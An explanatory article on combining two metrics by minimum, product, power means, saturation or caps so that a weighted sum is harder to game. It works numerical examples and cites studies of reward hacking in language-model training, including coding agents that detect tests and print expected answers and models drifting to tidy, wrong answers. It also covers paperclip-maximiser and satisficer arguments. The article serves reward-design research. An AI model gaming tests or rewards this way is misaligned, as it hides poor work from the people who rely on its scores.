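# Combining two metrics by minimum, product, saturation or cap instead of a weighted sum, as a defence against gaming

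## Why is a weighted sum of two metrics easy to game?

A composite score combines several measurements of performance into one number. A university may combine a researcher's publication count with grant income, and developers of language models combine a mark for correct answers with marks for layout or length. The usual method is to give each measurement a weight and add up the results. The person or AI system being scored can game the sum by finding an easy way to raise one measurement without doing better work. Designers have tried to discourage this by taking the smaller of the two measurements, multiplying them, giving less credit for each further increase in one, or ignoring everything above a cap.

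Gaming a metric means raising it in ways that don't improve the quality it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who knows too little to act on a goal directly and so acts on a measurable proxy. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. This can happen through metric manipulation, in which somebody sets the metric and changes nothing else. For example, a teacher can change the marks on a test without the pupils learning any more.

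Adding a second metric is a common defence against gaming, and *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) explains its appeal. A metric that covers only part of a goal draws attention away from the rest. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, for example, science and art add nothing to it. Different metrics also tend to reward different behaviour, so an agent that pursues one will often do worse on another. Adding metrics doesn't help when a single trick raises all of them, as when pupils cheat on the tests in every subject.

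The primary metric, P, is the measure closest to the task's stated goal. For a coding agent it might be the number of tests that its program passes. The secondary metric, S, is a second measure that the designer adds, either to catch gaming of P or to reward a further property such as brevity. An aggregation rule is the function that turns the two metrics into one score. The weighted sum is the simplest such rule:

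score = (1 − λ)P + λS

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the secondary metric.

### An agent with ten units of effort

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort and spends q of them on honest work and g on gaming, so that q + g = 10. A coding agent, for instance, can write a program that solves the problem, or it can write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Each unit of honest work adds 1 to the primary metric, while each unit of gaming adds 3, because faking a pass takes less effort than earning one. The secondary metric, perhaps a reviewer's mark for the program, responds to honest work alone. The true value of the output is q as well:

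P = q + 3g  
S = q  
true value = q

Putting these into the weighted sum gives (1 − λ)(q + 3g) + λq, which simplifies to q + 3(1 − λ)g. Since q equals 10 − g, the score becomes

score = 10 + g(2 − 3λ)

When λ is below 2/3, the bracket is positive, so each unit of gaming raises the score and the agent puts all its effort into gaming. When λ is above 2/3, each unit of gaming lowers the score, so the agent does none. At exactly 2/3, the agent scores 10 however it divides its effort. With equal weights, the agent earns 15 points by putting all its effort into gaming and 10 by putting it all into honest work, so it games and delivers a worthless program.

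The threshold of 2/3 depends on how much each unit of gaming adds to the primary metric, which the designer may not know. If each unit added k instead of 3, the threshold would be 1 − 1/k, so an exploit ten times as productive as honest work would raise it to 0.9. A safe weight can therefore become unsafe when the agent discovers a more productive exploit.

In this example, S tracks the true value perfectly, so a designer who knew this would set λ to 1 and drop P. Real secondary metrics miss part of the goal or can be exploited too, so designers keep P in the score.

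### Compensation and sudden switches

With equal weights, the gaming agent ends up with S = 0, meaning the reviewer found nothing of value in the program, but the agent still scores higher overall because P = 30 more than offsets the loss. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, calls the weighted sum "fully compensatory", meaning that a gain on one criterion can offset a deterioration in another. Losing a unit of S always lowers the weighted sum by λ, and gaining a unit of P always raises it by 1 − λ, whatever the current values of S and P. Each unit of effort shifted from work to gaming adds 2 to P and takes 1 from S, so if shifting the first unit raises the weighted sum, shifting the tenth raises it by the same amount.

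Because this rate is constant, the agent also never settles on a mix of gaming and honesty. At λ = 0.66, full gaming scores 10.2 and honesty scores 10, so the agent games fully. At λ = 0.67, full gaming scores 9.9, so the agent becomes wholly honest. Raising the weight by 0.01 therefore raises the true value of the output from 0 to 10.

The shape of the trade-off between the metrics determines how abruptly the agent switches. In this example, the pairs of S and P that the agent can reach form a straight line. If gaming had diminishing returns, with P = q + 3g − 0.1g², the line would bulge outward and the agent would mix its efforts, with 5 units of gaming at λ = 0.5, 2.5 units at λ = 0.6 and none from 2/3 upward. If gaming became more productive with practice, the line would bend inward, and the agent would again choose one end of the line or the other.

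Frommann tested both kinds of curve, trying 99 weights from 0.01 to 0.99 and recording which of 10,001 points on each curve had the best weighted sum. Lower is better for both of his criteria, so the curve he calls concave corresponds to one that bends inward when higher is better. On that curve, the best point was always one of the two endpoints, and the weight determined which. The curve contains a balanced compromise where both criteria are about 0.562, but at equal weights its weighted sum is also about 0.562, while either endpoint's is 0.5. On the curve with the opposite bend, some weights led to intermediate points, although many still led to the ends.

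The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) treats weighted sums as problematic when nobody knows the shape of the trade-off in advance. A designer who has not yet seen the exploit doesn't know that shape.

### How a language model responds to a reward

Unlike the agent in the example, which works out its best response in one step, a language model reaches its behaviour through many small adjustments. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks the answer against a known solution, or a reward model, which developers train on human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained only to maximise a learned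 reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

For that reason developers often add a KL penalty, a training cost for moving the model's output distribution away from its starting point. In the textbook's notation, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the fixed reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty bounds how much the model changes but leaves the direction of the change open, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out. A move towards honest work can cost as much as a move towards gaming. In the effort example, such a penalty could keep the agent from going all the way to g = 10, but the weighted sum would still slope towards gaming at any λ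 below 2/3. Some recent training projects leave the penalty out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the training algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It scores each answer relative to the group of answers the model wrote for the same prompt, so it doesn't need a separate "critic" model to supply a baseline. To calculate an answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

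When there are several metrics, developers commonly add the rewards and then standardise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a group of two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer earns 0 and the other earns 1, their advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the second answer meets both criteria and earns 2, the advantages are the same, so training pushes the model no harder towards an answer that meets both criteria than towards one that meets only one.

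### A rising total and falling accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, traced how a fixed sum of rewards went wrong in training on maths problems. The sum gave equal weight to three rewards, each ranging from 0 to 1. The accuracy reward, which serves as the primary metric, measures whether the final answer is correct. The format reward is 1 if the response is a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length reward is 1 up to 2,800 tokens (words or fragments of words) and falls to 0 at 3,000.

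Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, even though the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose by about 0.70, which more than offset the loss of about 0.17 in accuracy. The model had moved to short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which earn 2 points out of a possible 3.

Here the secondary metrics were the easy ones to satisfy, and they were valid, since the responses really did have the right layout and length. The model gamed the total. Yuan and colleagues stress that this kind of failure can happen even when every individual reward is valid. The case also differs from the effort example because the highest score was where the designers wanted it. A response that is tidy, short and correct earns all 3 points, but the model got stuck before reaching that score.

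Standardisation within groups helps to explain why. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem. If all eight meet the format and length rules but are wrong, they all earn 2, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no training signal about accuracy. If one of the eight is correct but breaks both rules, it earns 1 against a group mean of 1.875, and the algorithm makes the correct answer less likely. Liu and colleagues observed a similar order of events in a model trained on correctness and length. The length reward reached its maximum within roughly 100 steps while correctness dipped. In a larger model, modest cuts to the length weight made little difference.

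Yuan and colleagues kept the weighted sum but recalculated its weights during training. A reward got more weight when its average lagged behind the others, fluctuated, or stopped improving. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, averaged over three maths benchmarks on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 |
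| Equal, fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 |

Training with fixed weights left the model worse at maths than before. Adaptive weights reversed that but lowered the format score by about 24 points and the length score by about 25. The format score fell most on AIME, the hardest of the three benchmarks, from 93.44 to 42.71. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to long chains of reasoning that hit the token limit before the model could close the required blocks. An equal average of accuracy, format and length is still higher with fixed weights, at 75.35 against 66.75, so the case for adaptive weights depends on treating accuracy as the most important metric.

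Giving accuracy a larger fixed weight helped less. With weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, average accuracy reached 45.92, still below that of the untrained model. Under those weights, a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements earns 1.5 points, the same as a correct answer that fails both.

The weighted sum was not the only cause of the collapse. With the same equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached an accuracy of 54.34 under PPO, an older algorithm that does not standardise rewards within groups of answers. Not every model collapsed. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, fixed weights raised accuracy from 8.49 to 15.87, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.60 with almost no loss in format or length. These results come from single training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

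Yuan and colleagues also ran an experiment with two rewards, one for answer correctness and one for citation quality. In one response, the model cited the passage containing the name the question asked for, but described a government department at length and never gave the name. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, equal weights raised the citation score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 38.87 to 71.71 while correctness fell from 21.67 to 14.83. On ASQA, another question set, the same weights raised both scores.

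## How does each rule reward one more unit of the gamed metric?

The marginal return to P is how much the score rises when P rises by one unit and S stays fixed. It is always 1 − λ under the weighted sum, but depends on P, S, or both under the nonlinear rules.

An agent deciding whether to game also has to consider the marginal return to S, because gaming takes effort away from honest work. In the effort example, where each unit of effort shifted to gaming adds 2 to P and takes 1 from S, the shift pays as long as

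2 × (marginal return to P) > marginal return to S

In a weighted sum, neither side changes as gaming increases. A nonlinear rule can give the agent a reason to stop gaming by making the left side fall or the right side rise.

### Formulas and marginal returns

| Rule | Score | Marginal return to P | Marginal return to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (1 − λ)P + λS | 1 − λ | λ |
| Minimum | min(P, S) | 1 if P < S, 0 if P > S | 0 if P < S, 1 if P > S |
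| Product | P × S | S | P |
| Weighted geometric mean | P^(1−λ) × S^λ | (1 − λ)(S/P)^λ | λ(P/S)^(1−λ) |
| Harmonic mean | 2PS/(P + S) | 2S²/(P + S)² | 2P²/(P + S)² |
| Saturating sum | aP/(P + b) + S | ab/(P + b)² | 1 |
| Capped sum | min(P, c) + S | 1 if P < c, 0 if P > c | 1 |

Under both the minimum and the capped sum, one more unit of P adds 1 to the score below a threshold and 0 above it. The designer fixes the capped sum's threshold, c, in advance, while the minimum's threshold is S, which rises and falls with the agent's performance on the secondary metric.

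A saturating function lowers the return gradually. The table uses aP/(P + b), which approaches a ceiling of a and reaches half of it when P equals b. With a = 40 and b = 10, the marginal return to P is 1 when P is 10, the same as in the plain sum P + S, and 0.25 when P is 30. Some other saturating functions, such as the natural logarithm of P, have no ceiling, even though their marginal return (1/P for the logarithm) keeps shrinking.

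The logarithm of the weighted geometric mean is (1 − λ) ln P + λ ln S, a weighted sum in which both metrics saturate. Taking a logarithm never changes which of two scores is higher, so an agent choosing between known outcomes would make the same choice under either formula. Taking a square root also preserves this order, so the product and the equal-weight geometric mean, which is the product's square root, have the same best response. Their best responses can differ when outcomes are uncertain and the agent maximises its average score, because the square root shrinks large scores more than small ones.

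### When the return depends on the other metric

In a weighted sum, a saturating sum or a capped sum, the marginal return to P does not depend on S. In a product, it equals S. If S is a reviewer's mark, a coding agent with a mark of 10 gains 10 points from each extra unit of P, while one with a mark of 1 gains 1 point. In a geometric mean, the return to P also rises with S, but it falls as P rises.

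Designers of national statistics have argued over whether the reward for improving one metric should depend on the levels of the others. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. In 2010 the programme replaced the index's arithmetic mean, which is an equal-weight sum, with a geometric mean. Anand (2018) calculated in *Recasting Human Development Measures* that an extra year of life expectancy adds the same amount to every country's index under the arithmetic mean, whereas under the geometric mean it adds more in countries with higher incomes and more schooling.

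Under the geometric mean, an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe adds less than a quarter as much to the index as it would in a country with an income score of 0.8 and the same schooling and life expectancy. Zimbabwe's income per head in 2010 was $176, barely above the $163 that the index treated as zero, so its income score was about 0.01. The geometric mean includes the cube root of the income score, which is about 0.22 for Zimbabwe and 0.93 for the other country. Ravallion (2012) found that the new formula had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries. By his calculation, which Anand quotes, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo, with its schooling and income unchanged.

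Anand recommends going back to the arithmetic mean, arguing that a year of life matters as much in a poor country as in a rich one. His objection also applies to other scores in which each metric measures something valuable in itself. It is weaker when S is used as evidence of whether P is genuine. For example, if a reviewer finds nothing of value in a program, the designer has good reason to give it little credit for the tests it passes. However, the rule also gives an agent with a low S little reward for honest improvements in P.

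The same property strengthens the incentive to improve a weak metric. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that a country has more reason to work on its low scores under geometric than under linear aggregation. In the effort example, an agent that spends 9 of its 10 units on gaming has P = 28 and S = 1. Under the equal-weight geometric mean, its marginal return is about 0.09 for P and 2.65 for S. Moving effort back to honest work therefore raises the agent's score under this rule but would lower it under the equal-weight sum.

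### One family of averages

The weighted sum, geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum all belong to a single family, the power means:

M = [(1 − λ)P^r + λS^r]^(1/r)

Setting the exponent r to 1 gives the weighted sum. As r approaches 0, the formula approaches the weighted geometric mean. At r = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as r falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The product belongs to the family only in that it ranks outcomes in the same order as the equal-weight geometric mean. For P = 30 and S = 10 with equal weights, the sum gives 20, the geometric mean about 17.3, the harmonic mean 15 and the minimum 10.

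Economists use the same formula to describe how inputs combine into output, or goods into satisfaction, and call it a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues (2024) apply it to problems with several objectives in *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization*, where the geometric mean is a Cobb–Douglas function and the minimum is a Leontief function. The sign of the exponent varies between authors. In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores how much firms and industries could gain from AI, the exponent is +1 for the harmonic mean and plus infinity for the minimum.

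The exponent determines how easily one metric can replace the other. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives the elasticity of substitution, here written σ, as

σ = 1/(1 − r)

σ measures how strongly the agent shifts towards P when gaming becomes more productive, meaning that it can get more P for each unit of S it gives up. It is approximately the percentage rise in the agent's chosen ratio of P to S for each 1 per cent improvement in that rate of exchange. A small improvement leads to a large shift towards P when σ is high, and to no change in the ratio when σ = 0.

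The next table shows how far P can compensate for S under each rule. Suppose P and S both start at 10 and S then falls to 8. The third column gives the value of P needed to restore the equal-weight score to 10. The last column gives the highest score an agent could approach by raising P while S stayed at 10.

| Exponent r | Elasticity σ | P needed to offset the fall in S | Ceiling on the score when S = 10 |
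|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (sum) | infinite | 12 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12.2 | none |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 1 | 12.5 | none |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.5 | 13.3 | 20 |
| −4 | 0.2 | impossible | 11.9 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0 | impossible | 10 |

The sum, geometric mean and harmonic mean require similar increases in P to offset a small loss of S, but very different increases to offset a large one. If S and P both start at 10 and S falls to 5, the sum needs P = 15 to restore the score and the geometric mean needs P = 20. Under the harmonic mean, no finite P is enough, because with S = 5 the score approaches 10 but never reaches it.

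The geometric mean always allows compensation as long as S is above zero. With equal weights, the agent can make up for halving S by doubling P, and with λ = 2/3, it has to quadruple P. For this reason, *May's Instability in Large Economies* (2019), a study of firms that buy inputs from one another, classifies the Cobb–Douglas case as "perfect substitutability". The Human Development Report justified its geometric mean by claiming the opposite, that the dimensions were no longer perfect substitutes. It was using the usual economic definition, under which perfect substitutes exchange at a constant rate, whereas under the geometric mean each further unit of S lost takes more P to replace.

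When r is below 0, the low metric becomes a bottleneck, which gets more severe as r becomes more negative. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about economic growth, also uses a negative exponent so that tasks that are still hard to do limit total output.

A designer might choose a moderately negative exponent over the minimum because measurements contain errors. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* adopts a CES formula partly because it is less sensitive to error in individual scores. That is true when the metrics are close together but can be false when they are far apart. If P and S are both 10 and an error lowers one of them to 9, the minimum falls by 1 and the harmonic mean by about 0.5. If P is 30 and an error lowers S from 10 to 9, the minimum still falls by 1, but the harmonic mean falls by about 1.15.

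### Letting the gamed metric grow without limit

The most important difference between these rules is whether the score has a ceiling when S stays fixed and P keeps growing. Suppose S stays at 10 while an agent inflates P from 10 to 1,000. The minimum stays at 10. The harmonic mean rises from 10 to 19.8, close to its ceiling of 2S, or 20. The geometric mean rises from 10 to 100 and the product from 100 to 10,000, and neither has a ceiling.

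The harmonic mean, 2PS/(P + S), has a ceiling of 2S, because dividing the top and bottom by P gives 2S/(1 + S/P), and S/P approaches zero as P grows. With unequal weights the ceiling becomes S/λ, where λ is the weight on S, so putting less weight on S raises the limit on what gaming can achieve. At λ = 0.1, the ceiling is ten times S. A power mean has a ceiling if and only if its exponent is negative.

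The saturating and capped sums also have ceilings. With S = 10, the score 40P/(P + 10) + S approaches 50 as P grows, and min(P, 16) + S can't exceed 26. Lowering S by one unit lowers each ceiling by one unit, whereas the harmonic mean's ceiling is proportional to S and so falls to zero along with it.

Under the product, one more unit of P adds S points at every level of P. With S = 10, raising P from 1,000 to 1,001 adds 10 points, just as raising it from 10 to 11 does. Multiplication therefore doesn't give diminishing credit for each metric, though people sometimes assume it does. The return is highest when S is high, so an agent with excellent marks from the reviewer gains the most from each unit of faked test results. The geometric mean does have diminishing returns. With equal weights and S = 10, its marginal return to P falls from 0.5 at P = 10 to 0.05 at P = 1,000, but the total still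 grows without limit as P rises.

A product is bounded only if its metrics are. If P is the share of tests passed, P × S can't exceed S because P can't exceed 1, but if P is a count of tests, citations or sales, the formula doesn't limit it. In the effort example, gaming under the product stops short of the extreme only because it uses effort that would otherwise raise S. If an exploit took no effort away from honest work, S would stay at 10 and every further unit of gaming would raise the product.

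### The effort example under each rule

When the agent spends g of its 10 units of effort on gaming, the metrics are

P = 10 + 2g  
S = 10 − g

For the smooth rules, the agent stops gaming when twice the marginal return to P equals the marginal return to S.

**Product and equal-weight geometric mean.** The marginal returns under the product are S and P, so the agent stops when 2S = P:

2(10 − g) = 10 + 2g, which gives g = 2.5

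The product rises from 100 with no gaming to 108 with one unit and 112 with two, stays at 112 with three, and falls to 108 with four. Its maximum is 112.5, at g = 2.5.

**Harmonic mean.** Here the stopping condition is 2S² = P², or P ≈ 1.414S:

10 + 2g = 1.414(10 − g), which gives g ≈ 1.21

Under the **minimum** rule, the score is always S, which equals 10 − g, because P is never below S. Each unit of gaming lowers the score by one, so the agent does no gaming.

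**Capped sum.** Up to the cap, P and S each have a marginal return of 1, so gaming gains 2 and loses 1 for each unit of effort. Beyond the cap, it gains nothing and still loses 1. The agent therefore games until P reaches the cap:

10 + 2g = c, which gives g = (c − 10)/2

A cap of 16 leads to 3 units of gaming. With a cap of 10, the agent reaches the cap through honest work alone and doesn't game the metric.

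**Saturating sum.** For 40P/(P + 10) + S, the marginal return to P is 400/(P + 10)² and the marginal return to S is 1. The agent stops when 800 = (P + 10)²:

P = 28.28 − 10 = 18.28, which gives g ≈ 4.14

| Rule | Units of gaming | P | S (true value) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal-weight sum | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Saturating sum, 40P/(P + 10) + S | 4.14 | 18.28 | 5.86 |
| Capped sum, c = 16 | 3 | 16 | 7 |
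| Product or geometric mean | 2.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.21 | 12.43 | 8.79 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Capped sum, c = 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All of the nonlinear rules in the table do better than the equal-weight sum, but their ranking depends partly on the parameters. Replacing 40 with 20 in the saturating sum halves the return to P, and the agent no longer gains from even the first unit of gaming. The capped sum can lead to anything from no gaming to full gaming, depending on c.

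The right cap also depends on how much effort the agent has. Suppose a weaker agent has only 6 units, and honest work gives it P = 6 and S = 6. Under a cap of 10, it would spend 2 units on gaming to raise P to 10, even though the same cap keeps the stronger agent honest. The minimum would keep the weaker agent honest too, because raising P above its own S wouldn't raise its score.

For the equal-weight power means, one formula covers every case. The agent chooses its effort so that

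P/S = 2^σ

where 2 is the amount of P gained for each unit of S lost. The geometric mean has σ = 1, so P ends up at twice S. The harmonic mean has σ = 0.5, so the ratio is the square root of 2. An exponent of 0.5 has σ = 2 and a ratio of 4, which means 5 units of gaming. An exponent of −4 brings gaming down to about 0.47 units. Only the minimum brings it to zero at equal weights.

The geometric mean never leads to full gaming when both metrics have positive weight, because it is a Cobb–Douglas function and therefore a "barrier". Lampariello and colleagues use that term for a function that has one constant value wherever any component is zero and a higher value wherever all components are positive. An agent that games with all its effort has S = 0 and scores zero, so it can always do better by spending some effort on honest work.

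### What happens when the designer changes the weight

With unequal weights, the stopping condition for the geometric mean is 2(1 − λ)S = λP. Substituting the expressions for P and S gives

2(1 − λ)(10 − g) = λ(10 + 2g)

20 − 30λ = 2g

g = 10 − 15λ

The amount of gaming falls steadily as the weight on S rises, reaches zero at λ = 2/3, and stays at zero above that weight. Under the sum, the agent instead jumps from full gaming to none at the same threshold. The table gives the units of gaming for a range of weights.

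| λ | Sum | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 10 | 7 | 3.79 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.21 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.66 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thresholds coincide because P and S are equal when the agent is honest. Wherever the metrics are equal, every power mean with a finite exponent has the same marginal returns as the sum, 1 − λ for P and λ for S. The first small amount of gaming therefore changes the score at the sum's rate of 2 − 3λ under all of them. They differ in how quickly that rate falls once P exceeds S. The minimum is an exception because it has a kink where the metrics are equal. All of this assumes that the designer has scaled the two metrics so that honest work scores the same on both.

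A badly chosen weight does less damage when the agent responds gradually. Suppose a designer sets λ = 0.7, which prevents gaming under all of these rules when a unit of gaming adds 3 to P. If the agent then finds an exploit that adds 10, the threshold rises to 0.9 under both the sum and the geometric mean. Under the sum, the agent switches entirely to gaming and the true value of its output falls from 10 to 0. Under the geometric mean, it spends about 2.2 units on gaming and the true value falls to about 7.8. It spends about 0.9 units on gaming under the harmonic mean and still none under the minimum.

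Even a far more productive exploit has a limited effect under the geometric mean. If each unit of gaming adds k to P, the same derivation gives

g = 10(1 − λ) − 10λ/(k − 1)

As k grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and gaming approaches 10(1 − λ). With equal weights, the agent never spends more than half its effort on gaming, however productive the exploit is. P and the score can still become arbitrarily large, so a high score is weak evidence of the output's true value.

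### When both metrics are pass or fail

Many of the rewards used to train language models are either 0 or 1, and on such metrics several of the rules become identical. The minimum and the product of P and S are both 1 if P and S are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The same is true of the geometric mean, provided both weights are positive, and of the harmonic mean if the designer sets it to 0 whenever either metric is 0. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) calls the minimum of two binary rewards the "AND rule". Multiplying the rewards would have given each response the same score as taking the minimum.

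The equal-weight sum gives 0.5 to a response that passes only one of the two tests, whichever it is. Yuan and colleagues call this "profile aliasing", meaning that different combinations of rewards produce the same total, and the training algorithm receives only the total. The AND rule has more aliasing, since a response that passes one test gets the same score as a response that passes neither. This stops a response from earning credit by passing only the easy test, but it also removes credit for passing only the hard one.

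The minimum and the product are equivalent only if the designer combines the metrics response by response. Suppose half of a model's responses pass only the primary test and the other half pass only the secondary test. Each response scores 0 under both rules. But if the designer first averages each metric over all the responses, P and S are both 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. The rules also diverge when the metrics can take values between 0 and 1. For a program that passes 90 per cent of its tests and has a reviewer's mark of 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 and the product is 0.45. Faking passes on the remaining tests would leave the minimum unchanged but raise the product to 0.5.

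Li and colleagues propose a gate, a rule that gives credit for one metric only if the other is satisfied. With one primary and one secondary metric, their formula is

score = P(1 + γS)/(1 + γ)

where γ is a positive number that sets how much S matters. (They write it as λ.) In their experiments they set γ to 1, so a response earns 0 if it fails the primary test, 0.5 if it passes only that test, and 1 if it passes both. Unlike the AND rule, the gate keeps some credit for a response that passes the primary test alone.

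The gate is meant to stop a model from collecting an easy secondary reward without doing the main task. It gives weaker protection when the agent can game P, because P earns credit even when S is zero. In the effort example, the formula leads to 3 units of gaming when γ = 1, compared with 2.5 under the product, and to 7.5 units when γ = 0.1. Swapping P and S in the formula, so that credit for P depends on S, lowers gaming to 2.25 units when γ = 1 and to zero when γ = 0.1.

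## Does limiting the return to a metric remove the incentive to push it to extremes?

A cap removes the reward for raising P beyond a chosen level, but it doesn't change which way of reaching that level takes the least effort. In the effort example, that is gaming, which raises P by 3 per unit of effort, compared with 1 for honest work. The earlier calculations assumed that the agent always uses all 10 units, so whatever it didn't need for gaming went into honest work. An agent that can leave effort unused may behave very differently.

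Suppose each unit of effort deducts 1.8 points from the agent's score. Under the plain sum P + S, a unit of gaming earns 3 points and a unit of honest work earns 2 (one through each metric), so the agent spends all ten units of effort on gaming and P reaches 30. Now the designer caps P at 10, the level that honest work reaches. Ten units of honest work earn 20 points, or 2 after the deduction. Three and a third units of gaming earn 10 points, or 4 after the deduction. The agent therefore games until P reaches the cap and then stops, since another unit of honest work would add 1 point through S and deduct 1.8. The cap has cut P from 30 to 10 and gaming by two thirds, but the program is still worthless. The agent does better with honest work only when the deduction is less than 1.5 points a unit.

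### Caps that are too high or too low

If the agent again spends all its effort and the cap is between 10 and 30, it games until P reaches the cap, as in the previous section. A cap above 30 has no effect.

A cap of 4 prevents gaming in this example, but it also discards any information in P above 4. Once P reaches 4, the score is 4 + S, so any further increase depends on the reviewer alone. If tidy comments impress the reviewer, the agent has a reason to polish its comments and no direct reason to make a fifth test pass.

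The right level for the cap is what honest work would achieve. That level depends on the task's difficulty as well as the agent's effort, so a single cap can be right for an easy problem and too high for a hard one.

### Functions that never become flat

With a saturating function, gaming the metric always raises the score, however high the metric already is. Under 40P/(P + 10), for example, raising P from 1,000 to 1,001 still adds about 0.0004 points, so an agent that can inflate P with no downside will keep doing so.

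If the agent loses points for each unit of P it fakes, it stops where the marginal return equals that loss. At a loss of 0.01 points per unit, it stops at P = 190. At 0.0001 points, it goes on to P = 1,990, so a hundredfold smaller loss leads to roughly ten times as much inflation. Under a cap, any loss per unit is enough to stop the agent at the cap. If there is no loss, the agent is indifferent to going further, so even a cap doesn't guarantee that P stays there.

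When P is the whole score, a saturating function may change nothing, because any strictly increasing function keeps the options in the same order, as the logarithm did earlier. If faking the tests gives P = 30 and honest work gives P = 10, faking also wins under ln P, √P and 40P/(P + 10). The function's shape matters when the score includes a second metric, because it then determines how much S the agent will give up for more P. The shape also matters when outcomes are uncertain or training includes a penalty.

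When outcomes are uncertain, limiting the return to P can favour an option with a lower average P. A 10 per cent chance of P = 1,000, with P = 0 otherwise, gives an average P of 100, which is higher than a certain P of 20. Under 40P/(P + 10), however, the gamble's average score is about 4, while the certain outcome scores about 26.7.

The effect of a KL penalty follows from the standard solution that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use in one of their proofs. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The size of the gap between two rewards therefore matters as well as their order. Suppose a model gives an honest answer with P = 10 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a gamed answer in the remaining one. With β = 5, training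 to the optimum makes the gamed answer this common:

| Reward | Gamed answer has P = 30 | Gamed answer has P = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| P | 5.2% | over 99.9% |
| 40P/(P + 10) | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| min(P, 16) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three rewards rank the gamed answer first, but the penalty holds it back much better when the reward gap is small.

### Making success more certain

An agent whose reward has a maximum can still gain by making the maximum more likely. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 points if its program passes every test and nothing otherwise. If an honest program has a 90 per cent chance of passing, it earns 9 points on average. Adding code that recognises the tests might raise the chance to 99 per cent, which adds 0.9 points to the average. A further trick that raises it to 99.9 per cent adds another 0.09.

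Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe an extreme version, in which a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips uses every available resource to be sure that it has made them and that its sensors are working. The article *Mild optimization* makes the same argument about a machine that gets a utility of 1 if it paints at least one car pink. The machine prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it turns all the matter it can reach into pink cars if that makes success slightly more likely. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* therefore reserves the word "task" for goals that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort. A goal with a capped score doesn't meet that condition if more effort always makes reaching the cap a little more likely.

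Each tenfold reduction in the chance of failure, though, adds only a tenth as much as the one before, so even a small penalty for using resources eventually makes the agent stop seeking more certainty. The certainty argument is therefore strongest for an agent that has plenty of resources and no penalty for using them. A bound also makes long shots unattractive. Without one, a plan with a 1 per cent chance of P = 10,000 averages 100, far more than a plan that almost always gives P = 10. With a cap of 10, the long shot averages 0.1.

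### Agents that settle for enough

Satisficing means accepting any option that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) considers an agent that is content with an expected nine paperclips. Once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, it can stop making and counting them. But Armstrong argues that if the agent can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected value, so the switch can't lower the expected number of paperclips and may raise it above the threshold.

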